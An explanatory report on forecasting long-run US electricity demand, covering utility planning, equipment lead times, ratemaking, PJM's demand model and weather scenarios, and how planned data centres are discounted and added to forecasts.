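# Forecasting long-run electricity demand and the risk of building ahead of it

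## Why power systems must be planned years ahead

Utilities (the companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses), grid operators and government agencies forecast how much electricity a region will use over the next 10 to 20 years. They use these forecasts to decide which power stations and transmission lines to build, and they have to decide early because construction takes years. A gas-fired power station ordered today may not run until the 2030s and may then run for 40 years, so whoever pays for it is betting on demand from customers who, in many cases, have not yet arrived. That bet has grown much larger in the United States since about 2023, when utilities began to forecast rapid growth in demand after two decades of almost none. Data centres account for most of the change.

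### Peak demand, energy and capacity

A forecast needs two numbers. Peak demand is the highest rate at which customers draw electricity in a period, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is the total they use over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh). Take a data centre that can draw 100 MW and on average draws 70% of that, day and night, all year:

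100 MW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 613,200 MWh

A customer that draws up to 100 MW might use 600,000 MWh a year, roughly as much as 57,000 American homes. A factory that draws 100 MW for eight hours on each of 250 working days uses only 200,000 MWh, but the grid must have 100 MW ready for either one on a hot weekday afternoon.

The ratio of average to peak demand affects what planners build. Average demand in the US is about 60% of the peak, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a yearly compilation of utility forecasts by the consultancy Grid Strategies. Demand from large data centres is much steadier. In 2024, Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, reported a ratio of 82% for the data centres it serves. Utilities usually cover a short peak with batteries or gas plants that run for a few hours at a time. Demand that continues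 through the night also requires a large supply of energy, from solar and wind farms or from gas plants that run most of the year.

Capacity is the most power that a plant, line or whole system can deliver at one moment. Planners want capacity to exceed the expected peak demand, and they call the excess the reserve margin. A system that expects a peak of 20,000 MW and has 23,000 MW of capacity has a reserve margin of 15%. The margin covers breakdowns, heatwaves and forecast errors. If the peak turns out 10% higher than forecast, at 22,000 MW, the margin falls to under 5%.

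Power production must, in most cases, match consumption at every moment. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (Tsuchida, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why utilities depend on advance planning more than most industries do. A factory that underestimates its sales can run down its stock for a while, but grids store very little electricity. When customers draw more than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, equipment disconnects to protect itself, and operators deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Batteries now help for a few hours at a time, but they cannot make up for a missing power station.

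Large grids can get by with a modest margin of spare capacity because they spread the risk of breakdown over hundreds of plants. A data centre that supplies its own power cannot spread the risk this way. The International Energy Agency calculates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that a data centre running on its own gas generators needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

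### What a data centre is, and why AI has enlarged it

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers, along with the cooling and backup power that keep them running. For years most handled websites, e-mail and company records, and the average one operating in the US still draws only about 30 to 60 MW.

AI models run on specialised chips that draw far more power in the same floor space. The IEA expects that by 2027 one advanced server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households. To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips at once. The chips must exchange results constantly, so companies usually put them on one site. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects that if past trends hold, the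 largest training run could soon use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022.

Wilson and colleagues found that the average size of proposed US data centres doubled from 150 MW to 300 MW between 2023 and 2024. In late 2025 they counted sixteen sites of a gigawatt or more that developers planned to open in 2026 and 2027. Their combined demand would be nearly 30 GW, about three times the peak demand of New York City. Developers do not finish every site they schedule, but even one this large can change the outlook for the utility that has to serve it.

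### How long each piece takes

The largest data centres in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database drawn from satellite images and permits, go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this takes a year longer when the developer also builds a power plant.

Power equipment takes longer to arrive, and gas turbines are the clearest case. In August 2026, Siemens Energy was quoting three years or more for a new turbine (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Its American rival GE Vernova was by then taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October, GE Vernova's gas orders and reservations had grown to 122 GW, and the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE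 Vernova, 2026). Buyers also need a site, permits, a fuel supply and a connection to the grid.

A grid connection or a new transmission line can take longer to complete than a power plant. The article *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes how the utility AEP Ohio could not keep up with demand from data centres in its territory and had to pause new connections for them.

| Project | Approximate lead time in years | Source |
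|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 | Epoch AI |
| Very large data centre with a power plant | 2–3 | Epoch AI |
| Transformer (changes the voltage between lines and users) | 2–3 | IEA |
| Gas turbine, order to delivery | 3–5 | Penrod; IEA |
| Solar, wind or battery project, with permits and grid studies | 5 | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |
| Grid connection, where queues are long | 5–10 | IEA |
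| Transmission line | 10 | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |
| Nuclear reactor (Plant Vogtle, Georgia) | 14–15, from state approval in 2009 | Public record |

Some of these waits could shrink. Crews can build a solar farm with batteries in a year or two, so most of its five years is spent on permits and studies, which governments and grid operators could speed up. Turbine makers are enlarging their factories. Vogtle, where two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, was the first American project to use its reactor design, and a repeat might go faster. For now, though, a developer can announce, build and switch on a data centre before a turbine ordered on the same day leaves the factory.

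Data-centre power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden that Arshad (2026) reported in November in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because data centres start from a small base. The lead times are better evidence of the problem.

### Who plans and who invests

In much of the American South and West, one company owns both the power stations and the wires across a territory, with the sole right and the duty to serve customers there. A state commission sets its prices. Every few years the utility files an integrated resource plan, which contains its forecast of peak demand and energy and the mix of plants, purchases and efficiency programmes that it thinks will meet them at least cost. If the commission accepts that customers need a new plant, and that the utility spent prudently on it, the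 cost enters the rate base: the investment on which the utility may earn a return from its customers. The utility's prices then have to bring in

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

*Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid*, a 2026 paper by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure against capping utility profits, gives an example of how a commission calculates the overall rate of return. If shareholders supply 52% of the money at an allowed return of 10%, and lenders supply 48% at 5% interest, the overall return is 5.2% + 2.4% = 7.6%. On a new plant that cost $1 billion, customers would pay $76 million in the first year for the return alone, $52 million of it to shareholders. Actual returns have been a little lower. Since 2020, commissions have allowed an average of 9.69% for shareholders and 7.12% overall.

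The commission does not guarantee this return, and a badly run utility will earn less. But the utility's profit grows with its rate base, so a high forecast that justifies new plants also suits its shareholders. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to over-invest, which is one reason commissions examine utility forecasts closely.

Elsewhere, private companies own most of the power stations and nobody promises them a return. This is the case in most of Texas, where ERCOT runs the grid, and in much of the territory of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. Generators sell electricity at a market price that changes through the day, and they build when they expect future prices to cover the cost. The wires are still regulated in both places and have their own rate base.

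Generators in PJM have a second source of income, the capacity auction. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve margin, and selects the cheapest set of generators that can cover the total, paying them to be available that year. (ERCOT holds no such auction and relies on very high prices in hours of scarcity.) The forecast therefore affects what customers pay before anyone has used the electricity. PJM's capacity costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the 2024 auction and $16.1 billion in the summer 2025 auction. The Institute for Energy Research, a group that campaigns for free energy markets, attributes the rise to higher demand forecasts. High prices are meant to attract new plants, but PJM held these two auctions less than a year ahead instead of the three years it had designed them for, and a developer without a turbine on order may wait until 2031 for one.

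### How growth stopped and came back

American planners once dealt with rapid growth as a matter of routine. Wilson and colleagues give the average yearly increase in electricity use by decade:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1950s | 8.5% |
| 1960s | 7.4% |
| 1970s | 4.2% |
| 1980s | 3.0% |
| 1990s | 2.4% |
| 2000s | 0.8% |
| 2010s | 0.2% |
| 2021–2024 | 0.9% |
| 2025–2030, utility forecasts | 5.7% |

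Electricity use would double in about eight and a half years at the growth rate of the 1950s, when households were buying their first refrigerators and washing machines, but would take about 350 years to double at the rate of the 2010s. Wilson and colleagues link the years of flat demand to efficient light bulbs, first compact fluorescents and then LEDs. Stricter appliance standards and the loss of heavy industry also held demand down.

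A forecaster who joined a utility in 2000 could spend twenty years predicting almost no growth in electricity demand and be nearly right every time. As late as 2023, Tsuchida and colleagues report, the industry's combined ten-year growth forecast had risen only from 0.6% to 1.1% a year. Construction also slowed. The US completed 322 miles of new high-voltage transmission line in 2023 and 888 miles in 2024, while a Department of Energy study had called for about 5,000 miles a year.

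Utilities now expect electricity use to rise 32% between 2025 and 2030, and peak demand to rise by 166 GW, or 3.7% a year. In 2022, they forecast that the peak would rise by only 24 GW over five years. Wilson and colleagues think the data-centre part of the new forecast is too high by roughly 25 GW.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency, expects a slower start. Its October 2026 forecast, summarised in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), is for consumption to grow 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. If the agency is right about those two years, use would have to grow by more than 8% a year, about the rate of the 1950s, in each of the next three to reach the utilities' total for 2030. Even forecasts one year out are unstable at present. RTO Insider's *EIA Predicts Strongest Power Demand Growth in Quarter Century* (2026)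 reported that in January the EIA had expected growth of 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, so within nine months the agency had reversed its forecast of which year would have faster growth.

### Two possible mistakes

Planners who trust a high demand forecast may build plants and lines that have too few customers to pay for them for decades. Some of these become stranded assets, which can no longer recover their cost. If planners distrust the forecast, they may build too little, so that prices rise, new factories and data centres wait for a connection, and operators cut people off when supply runs short. Both mistakes are hard to undo because a utility can't return a half-built power station, and a new one takes several years to build.

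Tsuchida and colleagues judged in 2024 that building too little could well cost more than building too much. But they assumed a climate policy that moves cars and heating onto electricity, and the five-year growth forecast available to them was 38 GW, less than a quarter of what utilities forecast now.

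## How a long-run demand forecast is calculated

PJM publishes a new 20-year forecast each winter, along with its equations and most of its assumptions, so an outsider can follow the whole calculation. In the January 2026 edition, still the latest in late November, PJM (2026) expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036, an average of 3.6% a year. It expects total electricity use to grow faster, at 5.3% a year, so average demand would rise from 62% of the peak to 74%, as one would expect if much of the new demand comes from data centres that run day and night.

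PJM first estimates how much electricity homes, businesses and factories will use each month, given the state of the economy and the equipment they own. It then feeds these estimates into hourly equations that account for the weather and the calendar. The equations for both stages are in PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026).

### Homes, businesses and factories

For homes, PJM multiplies the number of customers by the average use per customer. Customer numbers follow the number of households, which PJM takes from the economic forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. Average use has three parts:

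average use = b0 × heating + b1 × last month's heating + b2 × cooling + b3 × last month's cooling + b4 × other

PJM finds the coefficients b0 to b4 by regression, which picks the values that best fit past data, here monthly sales from 2015 to 2024. The terms for the previous month are probably there because a bill sent in August covers part of July.

Heating, cooling and other each need a calculation of their own. For cooling it is:

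cooling = appliance use × (people per household)^x × (income per household)^y × building factor × weather index

Appliance use is the electricity that air conditioners and heat pumps consume in an average home. It depends on saturation (the share of homes that own the appliance) and on the appliances' efficiency. The exponents x and y are elasticities, so if y is 0.2, a 10% rise in income raises use by about 2%. The building factor accounts for home size and insulation. The weather index compares the month's cooling degree days with those of 2016. Cooling degree days measure how far and for how long temperatures stay above a base level. The heating term works the same way. The term for other uses, such as refrigerators, lights and water heaters, has no weather index.

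An invented zone with a million customers shows how the parts combine. The example is for July, when nobody heats, with every coefficient set to 1 and last month's terms and the building factor ignored. Over ten years, average household size falls by 4% and household income rises by 15%, both with an elasticity of 0.2. The combined adjustment is 0.96^0.2 × 1.15^0.2 = 1.02.

| | July 2026 | July 2036 |
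|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Homes with central air conditioning | 70% | 76% |
| Use per air conditioner | 500 kWh | 430 kWh |
| Cooling per average home | 350 kWh | 327 kWh |
| Other use per average home | 500 kWh | 470 kWh |
| Adjustment for household size and income | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Average use per customer | 850 kWh | 813 kWh |
| Total residential use | 850,000 MWh | 861,500 MWh |

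The zone gains 6% in customers, more of them have air conditioning, and they are richer, but total use rises by only 1.4% because air conditioners become more efficient. If each air conditioner still used 500 kWh in 2036, total use would be about 919,000 MWh, an increase of 8%. The efficiency assumption affects this forecast more than the number of new homes does.

Something similar happens in the real forecast. PJM commissioned a review of its model from Itron, a company that supplies forecasting models to utilities. The *2022 PJM Model Review* (2022) found that the forecast was basically flat before PJM added electric vehicles, data centres and other adjustments, because use per customer was falling about as fast as the number of customers was rising. The 2026 forecast still shows this pattern in places where PJM adds no data centres. PJM expects the summer peak to grow by 0.1% a year or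 less over the next decade in the Atlantic City zone, on the Delmarva peninsula and in the Penelec zone in Pennsylvania. In the PPL zone, also in Pennsylvania, where PJM does add data centres, it expects growth of 6.4% a year.

The appliance figures are less local than they appear in the equations. Itron derives them from the EIA's Annual Energy Outlook for groups of several states, and PJM adjusts them with building simulations and the utilities' own surveys, some of which stop in 2013, 2014 or 2016. A miscellaneous category covers game consoles, dehumidifiers and anything else not listed separately. It has grown from about a fifth of household electricity use outside heating and cooling in 1998 to about half now.

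PJM forecasts commercial use in a similar way, but starts from electricity per square foot and multiplies it by an index of business activity. The index is weighted 30% on service employment, 30% on service output and 40% on the working-age population. If employment grows by 1%, output by 2% and the population not at all, the index rises by about 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9%. This works reasonably well for shops, schools and offices. But a data centre with a few dozen staff can draw as much power as a small city, and it hardly affects employment or population, which together make up 70% of the index.

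To forecast industrial demand, PJM combines the output of factories, mines and construction firms with the electricity they use per dollar of output. Moody's forecasts employment but not output for metropolitan areas, so PJM multiplies local employment in each of nine sectors by the state's output per worker to estimate local output. It then averages national figures for electricity used per dollar of output, weighting each sector by its share of the local economy.

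A few large plants often dominate industrial sales in a zone, so one closure can affect sales more than the economy does. Itron could not find a reasonable industrial model for Delmarva, where sales jumped from month to month and dropped in 2018, possibly because a large customer had shut down. The forecaster then holds industrial use at its current level and adjusts by hand for plants known to be opening or closing. PJM tries several models in each zone and rejects those whose coefficients have the wrong sign or that predict poorly on data left out of the fitting.

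### Adding the hours and the weather

The monthly results give PJM three indexes for each zone, for heating, cooling and other use, that change slowly over the years. To get from there to a peak, PJM fits a separate equation for each of the 24 hours of the day in each of about 20 zones, or roughly 500 equations in all. The data run from January 2016 to August 2025. In outline, each equation is:

demand = other index × calendar terms + heating index × cold-weather terms + cooling index × hot-weather terms

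PJM multiplies the weather by an index, so the same heatwave produces more demand in a year when more homes have air conditioning. The hot-weather terms combine temperature with humidity, wind and cloud, and use the temperature 6 and 24 hours earlier because buildings stay warm overnight. Extra terms that start at higher temperatures let demand rise faster or slower per degree on very hot days. The calendar terms cover months, weekdays and holidays. For example, an Independence Day that falls on a Saturday counts for 0.4 of one that falls on a Monday.

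Before fitting the equations, PJM corrects the meter readings. It adds back the demand that rooftop solar panels and peak-reduction programmes had removed from the readings, because it wants to model what customers used. In some zones, including those of AEP and of PSEG in New Jersey, it also subtracts the past demand of data centres, which it forecasts separately.

Itron tested this kind of model on Delmarva and found an average error of 2% to 3% in each hour. The error was only about 0.1 percentage points larger on data not used to fit the model, which suggests that the equations capture how demand responds to weather. But Itron gave the model the weather that had actually occurred, and a planner forecasting demand for 2036 doesn't know that year's weather or economic conditions.

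### How 403 scenarios become one forecast

PJM deals with unknown weather by replaying the past. It takes the hourly weather of each year from 1994 to 2024, 31 years in all, and runs it through the equations as if it happened in the forecast year. It also shifts each year's weather by up to six days forwards and six days backwards, which gives 13 versions. A heatwave that fell on a weekend in 1999 might have produced an unremarkable peak, while the same heatwave on a Tuesday could set a record. The number of scenarios for each forecast year is:

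31 weather years × 13 versions = 403

Each scenario has its own peak, the hour of highest demand. PJM ranks the 403 summer peaks from lowest to highest and uses the middle one as its main forecast. This is the median, or 50/50, forecast. If the rest of the model is right, the actual peak has an even chance of landing above or below it. Most planning studies use this forecast. The 90/10 forecast, or one-in-ten peak, is the value that 90% of the scenarios stay below. PJM uses it to study the grid under emergency conditions.

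If the years are independent, demand has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of reaching the one-in-ten peak at least once in ten years. The estimate of that peak rests on less evidence than 403 scenarios would suggest, because the 13 versions of each summer contain the same heatwaves. The top tenth of the ranking could come largely from three or four unusually hot years.

PJM moves the weather of all its zones together, which preserves the differences in when they peak. Chicago and New Jersey seldom have their hottest afternoon on the same day, so adding up every zone's highest peak would overstate what the whole system needs. Delmarva, for example, reached its own peak on August 12, 2021. When PJM as a whole peaked on August 24, Delmarva was 4°F cooler and drew 91.6% of its earlier maximum. Many utilities use a simpler method, building one "normal" year from past averages. That can work for a single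 area, but Itron warns that normal years built separately for each place may combine into weather that never occurs across a region.

### Trends, regressions and counting appliances

PJM's model combines older methods, some of which utilities still use alone. The simplest is to extend past growth. Electricity use grew 7.4% a year in the 1960s but 4.2% a year in the 1970s, so a planner in 1970 who assumed the 1960s rate would last another ten years would have overestimated use in 1980 by about a third. The method needs little data but leaves out the economy, population, policy and weather, according to *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues, 2025), a report by a task force of utility and grid forecasters.

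Econometric models estimate how demand has responded to such factors. Newer versions use machine learning to capture nonlinear relationships. All of these models need long, reliable records, and they assume that past relationships will continue. A regression of household demand on income, fitted before LED bulbs became cheap, would have predicted growth in lighting demand that never came.

End-use models start from the equipment that uses electricity. The forecaster counts the refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps, estimates how much electricity each one uses, and adds up the results. This makes it easy to include the effect of a new efficiency standard. However, these models need a lot of data, and the total may not match what the meters record.

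PJM uses a statistically adjusted end-use model, which builds the appliance estimate first and then uses regression to scale it to actual sales. Some of the companies in PJM's markets complained that sales from many years ago had too much influence on the forecast. PJM tried to use only the last ten years, but with one observation a year it could not get reasonable results. Itron solved this by switching to monthly sales, which give 120 observations over the same ten years.

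### Electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels

PJM gets its forecast of electric vehicles from the consultancy S&P Global, which estimates how many there will be, how far people will drive them and when they will charge them. The number of vehicles is hard to predict. S&P Global's *Electric Vehicle Charging Power Demand Forecast* (2024) showed charging demand in PJM growing 26-fold between 2025 and 2045, but this was already lower than the previous year's forecast. The 2025 edition cut the outlook again because sales of battery-electric cars had slowed.

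Peak demand also depends on when people charge their cars, because many cars starting to charge at 6 p.m. on a hot day add to the peak, while the same cars charging at 3 a.m. do not. S&P Global expects car drivers to charge later in the day in 2026 and more evenly through the day by 2040.

Heat pumps mostly raise winter demand, because they replace gas or oil heating with electricity. In severe cold, many also rely on backup electric heaters that draw far more power. Giraldez and colleagues expect winter morning peaks in grids along the East Coast to overtake the summer peak between 2030 and 2035. PJM expects its summer peak to stay above its winter peak throughout its forecast, though the winter peak grows faster, at 4.0% a year over the next decade. PJM includes heat pumps through the appliance data, but assumes no policies promoting electric heating beyond those already in the EIA's outlook.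 If a state pushed hard for heat pumps, winter demand could exceed the forecast.

Rooftop solar, by contrast, reduces what the grid must supply. PJM subtracts its output hour by hour, using the same weather that drives demand, so a cloudy scenario has less solar output as well as less need for cooling. Home batteries lower the forecast summer peak further because PJM assumes they will be available to discharge when it occurs, but owners may prefer to keep them full in case of a power cut.

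### Why planners now forecast every hour

Until its 2023 forecast, PJM modelled each day's total energy and its peak. It forecast the peak, then subtracted the solar output it expected between 4 and 5 p.m. This works as long as the peak stays at the same time of day, but solar panels change when it occurs.

On 12 August 2021, solar power delayed Delmarva's peak in grid demand by an hour. Customers used the most electricity between 4 and 5 p.m., but solar output fell from 133 MW to 94 MW over the next hour, so demand on the grid peaked then. As people install more panels, the peak moves further into the evening, until extra panels no longer reduce it. A model that still subtracted late-afternoon solar output would understate the capacity the system needs. Charging cars and discharging batteries can also move the peak, and not always in the same direction.

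Hourly forecasts are also easier to match with supply. A planner with a lot of solar power needs to know how much electricity customers will want at 8 p.m., when the sun has set, and whether the hot weeks that raise demand will also have too little wind to run wind farms. Hourly forecasts take much more computation, since one 20-year forecast for one area and one set of weather has 175,200 hourly values. Giraldez and colleagues think planners should use the finest detail their data can support, but note that many still work with yearly totals.

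### A warming climate

PJM makes no explicit assumption about climate change. Its scenarios replay the weather of 1994 to 2024. The midpoint of that record is 2009, 27 years before the summer of 2036. Itron found that average temperatures had risen by between 0.4°F and more than 1°F per decade, depending on the place, and by 0.8°F per decade in Delmarva. It recommended that PJM include the warming trend in its heating and cooling indexes.

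If the Delmarva trend continues, a typical day there in 2036 will be about 2°F warmer than in PJM's scenarios. In Itron's model of the zone, an extra 4°F through a hot afternoon adds about 290 MW, or 7.5% of the peak, so 2°F might add almost 4%. This estimate is rough because the hottest days may not warm at the same rate as the average. PJM forecasts no growth in Delmarva's summer peak over the decade, but warming alone could cause some. Milder winters would also reduce the need for heating.

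Climate models offer an alternative to a simple trend, but forecasters first have to convert their coarse results into local hourly weather. Giraldez and colleagues cite research showing that, for some places and variables, the choice of conversion method made more difference than the path of carbon emissions. They advise against relying on a single climate model. EPRI's *Load Forecasting for Planning Timescales*, guidance from the US power industry's research institute, recommends combining many years of past weather with climate projections to include extremes that a typical year would miss. EPRI also tested demand models on more than 60 grid areas and found that errors were largest at high temperatures in most areas. The models tended to predict too little demand in extreme heat and cold, probably because such days are rare in the data.

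### What the range leaves out

All 403 scenarios use Moody's September 2025 economic outlook and the same assumptions about appliances, cars and solar panels. The difference between the 50/50 and 90/10 forecasts therefore comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the weather, so the 90/10 forecast is not a reasonable worst case. If demand grew by 3.1% a year instead of 3.6%, the 2036 peak would be about 10 GW lower in every scenario.

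The yearly revisions give some idea of how much the other assumptions matter. In *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, PJM analyst Mooney (2026) compared the new forecast with the one from a year earlier. PJM had cut its forecast of the 2029 summer peak by 2.7%, or 4.6 GW, and raised its forecast of the 2040 peak by 7.8%, or 18.6 GW, although the weather record had hardly changed. Even the forecast for summer 2026, less than six months away at publication, fell by 1.6%. According to Utility Dive, stricter vetting of data centres and other large loads accounted for 0.7 percentage points of this drop, a weaker economic outlook for 0.5 and electric vehicles for 0.1.

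Planners can test such assumptions by varying them across several runs of the model. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, plans its transmission lines around three 20-year scenarios with different economies, policies and technologies. Some utilities also assign probabilities to each input, though Giraldez and colleagues note that this only helps if people trust the probabilities. A good range is much harder to draw up for economic growth than for July temperatures, because the past 31 years are a fair guide to next summer's weather but may not be to the future economy.

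A regression also cannot predict demand from customers who have no history. PJM's data contain thousands of hot afternoons but almost no examples of a single new customer that needs 300 MW, and in several zones no record of data-centre demand at all. PJM therefore asks utilities each year which large changes they expect, and adds data centres to the model's results. For the 2026 forecast, AEP and FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several of the zones, also asked PJM to add new industrial plants. PJM declined because its economic assumptions already covered the plants, and adding them would have counted the same growth twice.

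## How planned data centres are added to the forecast

Each July, PJM asks utilities for details of large new customers. They reply in September with a figure in megawatts for each future year. PJM decides over the autumn how much of this demand to accept, then publishes the forecast in January. In September 2026, twelve utilities presented additions for the 2027 forecast, mostly data centres, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

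The utilities start from their connection requests. A connection request is a developer's application to draw a stated amount of power at a stated place, and utilities receive far more of them than will ever become data centres. To turn a request into a line in the forecast, forecasters shrink it in steps:

forecast demand = capacity requested × realisation probability × share of ramp completed × utilisation

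The realisation probability is the chance that the developer builds the project and draws power. The ramp is the time a data centre takes to go from opening to full use, as its owner installs more servers. Utilisation is the share of its contracted capacity that the data centre draws at full use. For example, if a request for 1,000 MW has a 50% chance of going ahead, will be halfway through its ramp in the forecast year, and has a utilisation of 70%, it adds 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 175 MW to that year's forecast.

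### Why there are more requests than projects

A developer who wants to open one data centre quickly has good reason to apply to several utilities, because a grid connection can take years and it is hard to predict which utility will be fastest. An early application also costs little compared with a campus worth billions of dollars. Some applicants never intend to build. They secure land and a place in line for power, then sell the site to a company that does.

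PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, had inquiries from potential large customers totalling 9.4 GW at the end of June 2025, up from 6.4 GW three months earlier. The chief executive of its parent company, PSEG, told investors that he expected only about 10% to 20% of these inquiries to go ahead, Utility Dive reported. In Texas, requests clearly exceed what will be built. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) put ERCOT's queue at over 427 GW, more than five times its record peak demand of 85.5 GW.

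Duplicate requests can inflate the combined forecast even when each utility discounts them, because each utility judges only its own list. Suppose a developer applies to three utilities for a single 300 MW campus. Each utility considers the developer serious and assigns the request a probability of 50%, so the three forecasts together include 450 MW for a campus that will need at most 300 MW. If the developer is certain to build and the three sites are equally attractive, the right probability is one in three for each.

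No utility can correct for duplicate requests alone. PSEG (2025) told PJM that only developers know for certain whether they have applied elsewhere, not PJM, the utilities or an outside consultant. PJM has no central queue of large customers, and its rules do not bind data centres because they are not members. PJM (2025) proposed that utilities ask customers about duplicate requests, and this became a requirement for the 2027 forecast. The check still depends on honest answers from companies that may prefer to keep their plans secret.

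Even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. For the 2027 forecast, PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent estimate of data-centre demand. Its analysts, Stover and Patria (2026), try to separate duplicate requests from options that a developer is holding open. A company with requests for sites in Ohio and Virginia may plan to build on one of them, or on both if business is good. Deleting one request as a duplicate is correct only if the company will build on just one site.

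### How PJM discounts a request

PJM first checks what the customer and the utility have committed to, under the rules in its *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025). The strongest commitment is an electric service obligation, in which the customer commits to build the facility, use the power and pay the related charges. PJM also accepts a construction commitment, which requires the utility to build the grid equipment the customer needs. PJM classes projects with either commitment as firm and all others as non-firm. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auction.

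The "firm" label covers commitments of different strengths. A construction commitment may be an entry in the utility's own investment plan, with or without a payment from the customer. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) lists how PJM applied the rule in each zone. The four Exelon utilities, which serve Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, had a construction commitment and a deposit for every project they submitted, so all those projects counted as firm. In the PPL zone in Pennsylvania, projects with a signed service agreement were firm and those with only a letter of agreement were not. Dominion's whole forecast was firm because it was no higher than the demand already under contract.

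The realisation probability depends on how soon the project is due. For projects due within three years, PJM considers only those with a firm commitment. For projects due in three to eight years, a utility may propose its own probability if it has supporting evidence, such as the share of past projects at the same stage that went on to draw power. Otherwise PJM uses 50%. This default partly reflects a lack of evidence, since few data centres of this size have been through the process. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, names the lack of historical data as one of the main difficulties for forecasters.

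In most zones, PJM counted non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and halved them from then on. The remaining total was still far more than PJM thought the national market could support, so it scaled the non-firm projects down again, using national projections that left room for up to about 30 GW of data-centre growth in its region between 2025 and 2030. AEP, which serves parts of Ohio and several neighbouring states, kept its non-firm figure because PJM found that it had already reduced its requests by more than half.

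The start date and the ramp determine when the demand arrives. PJM requires a ramp of at least 36 months, while the Exelon utilities assumed five or eight years. The table shows the effect of ramp length, assuming demand rises in a straight line, for a data centre with a 300 MW contract that opens in January 2028 and eventually draws 70% of it, or 210 MW.

| Length of ramp | July 2028 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
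|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 105 MW | 210 MW | 210 MW |
| 3 years (PJM's minimum) | 35 MW | 105 MW | 175 MW |
| 5 years (Exelon) | 21 MW | 63 MW | 105 MW |
| 8 years (Exelon) | 13 MW | 39 MW | 66 MW |

If the opening slips by a year, every figure moves one column to the right and the data centre adds nothing in 2028. With a three-year ramp, the same delay cuts its demand in July 2029 from 105 MW to 35 MW. Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that a project will go ahead and how large it will eventually be, demand in the year that a capacity auction covers can be two-thirds below the forecast.

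PJM assumes that a data centre draws 70% of its contracted capacity unless the utility supports a different figure. It accepted about 73% from ODEC, a group of electricity cooperatives, and a higher rate from AEP, because both supplied data. Dominion calculated its utilisation and ramps from observed demand.

### Adding the result to the model

PJM subtracts the past demand of data centres before it fits its model. Otherwise, the model would project their growth into the future, and PJM would count that growth twice when it added the new projects. PJM then adds the demand of all data centres, old and new, to the model's result.

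PJM also publishes an adjustment for data centres, which is smaller than their total forecast demand. To calculate it, PJM runs the model a second time with data centres left in the history, then counts only the demand above that trend. Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, gives an invented example in which data centres draw 550 MW in the last year of the forecast. The published adjustment for that year is 310 MW, because the trend already includes the other 240 MW. The adjustment is easy to mistake for the total, which in this example would understate data-centre demand by more than 40%.

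### What changed in January 2026

PJM first applied the firm and non-firm rule in its January 2026 forecast. That forecast put the summer 2028 peak, which PJM uses in the capacity auction for that year, 4,414 MW (2.6%) below the previous year's forecast. Utility Dive reported that the forecast for summer 2027 also fell, by about 4 GW, which reduced the expected shortfall in the reserve margin to about 2.6 GW.

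The new forecast is lower than the old one until 2032 and higher after that, with a peak of about 222 GW in 2036. The rule explains part of this pattern, since PJM leaves out most uncommitted projects before 2030 and counts up to half of them afterwards. The weaker outlook for the economy and electric vehicles also contributed to the 4.4 GW cut, as it did for summer 2026.

The changes were much larger in individual zones. PJM cut its 2031 forecast by 3.7 GW (10.4%) for AEP and raised it by the same amount (16.5%) for ComEd, Exelon's utility in northern Illinois. These changes cancel out in the regional total, but grid planners in Illinois now have to prepare for customers who were not in the previous forecast. Four utilities, Dominion, AEP, ComEd and PPL, account for 74% of the forecast increase in PJM's yearly electricity use between 2026 and 2046, according to the energy data company Modo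 Energy.

### How PSE&G scores projects

PSE&G gives each request a likelihood between 0% and 100%, based on factors that include whether the developer controls the site, has put money into the project and can prove it has bought equipment. It also considers how complicated the construction is and how long the equipment takes to arrive (PSE&G, 2026).

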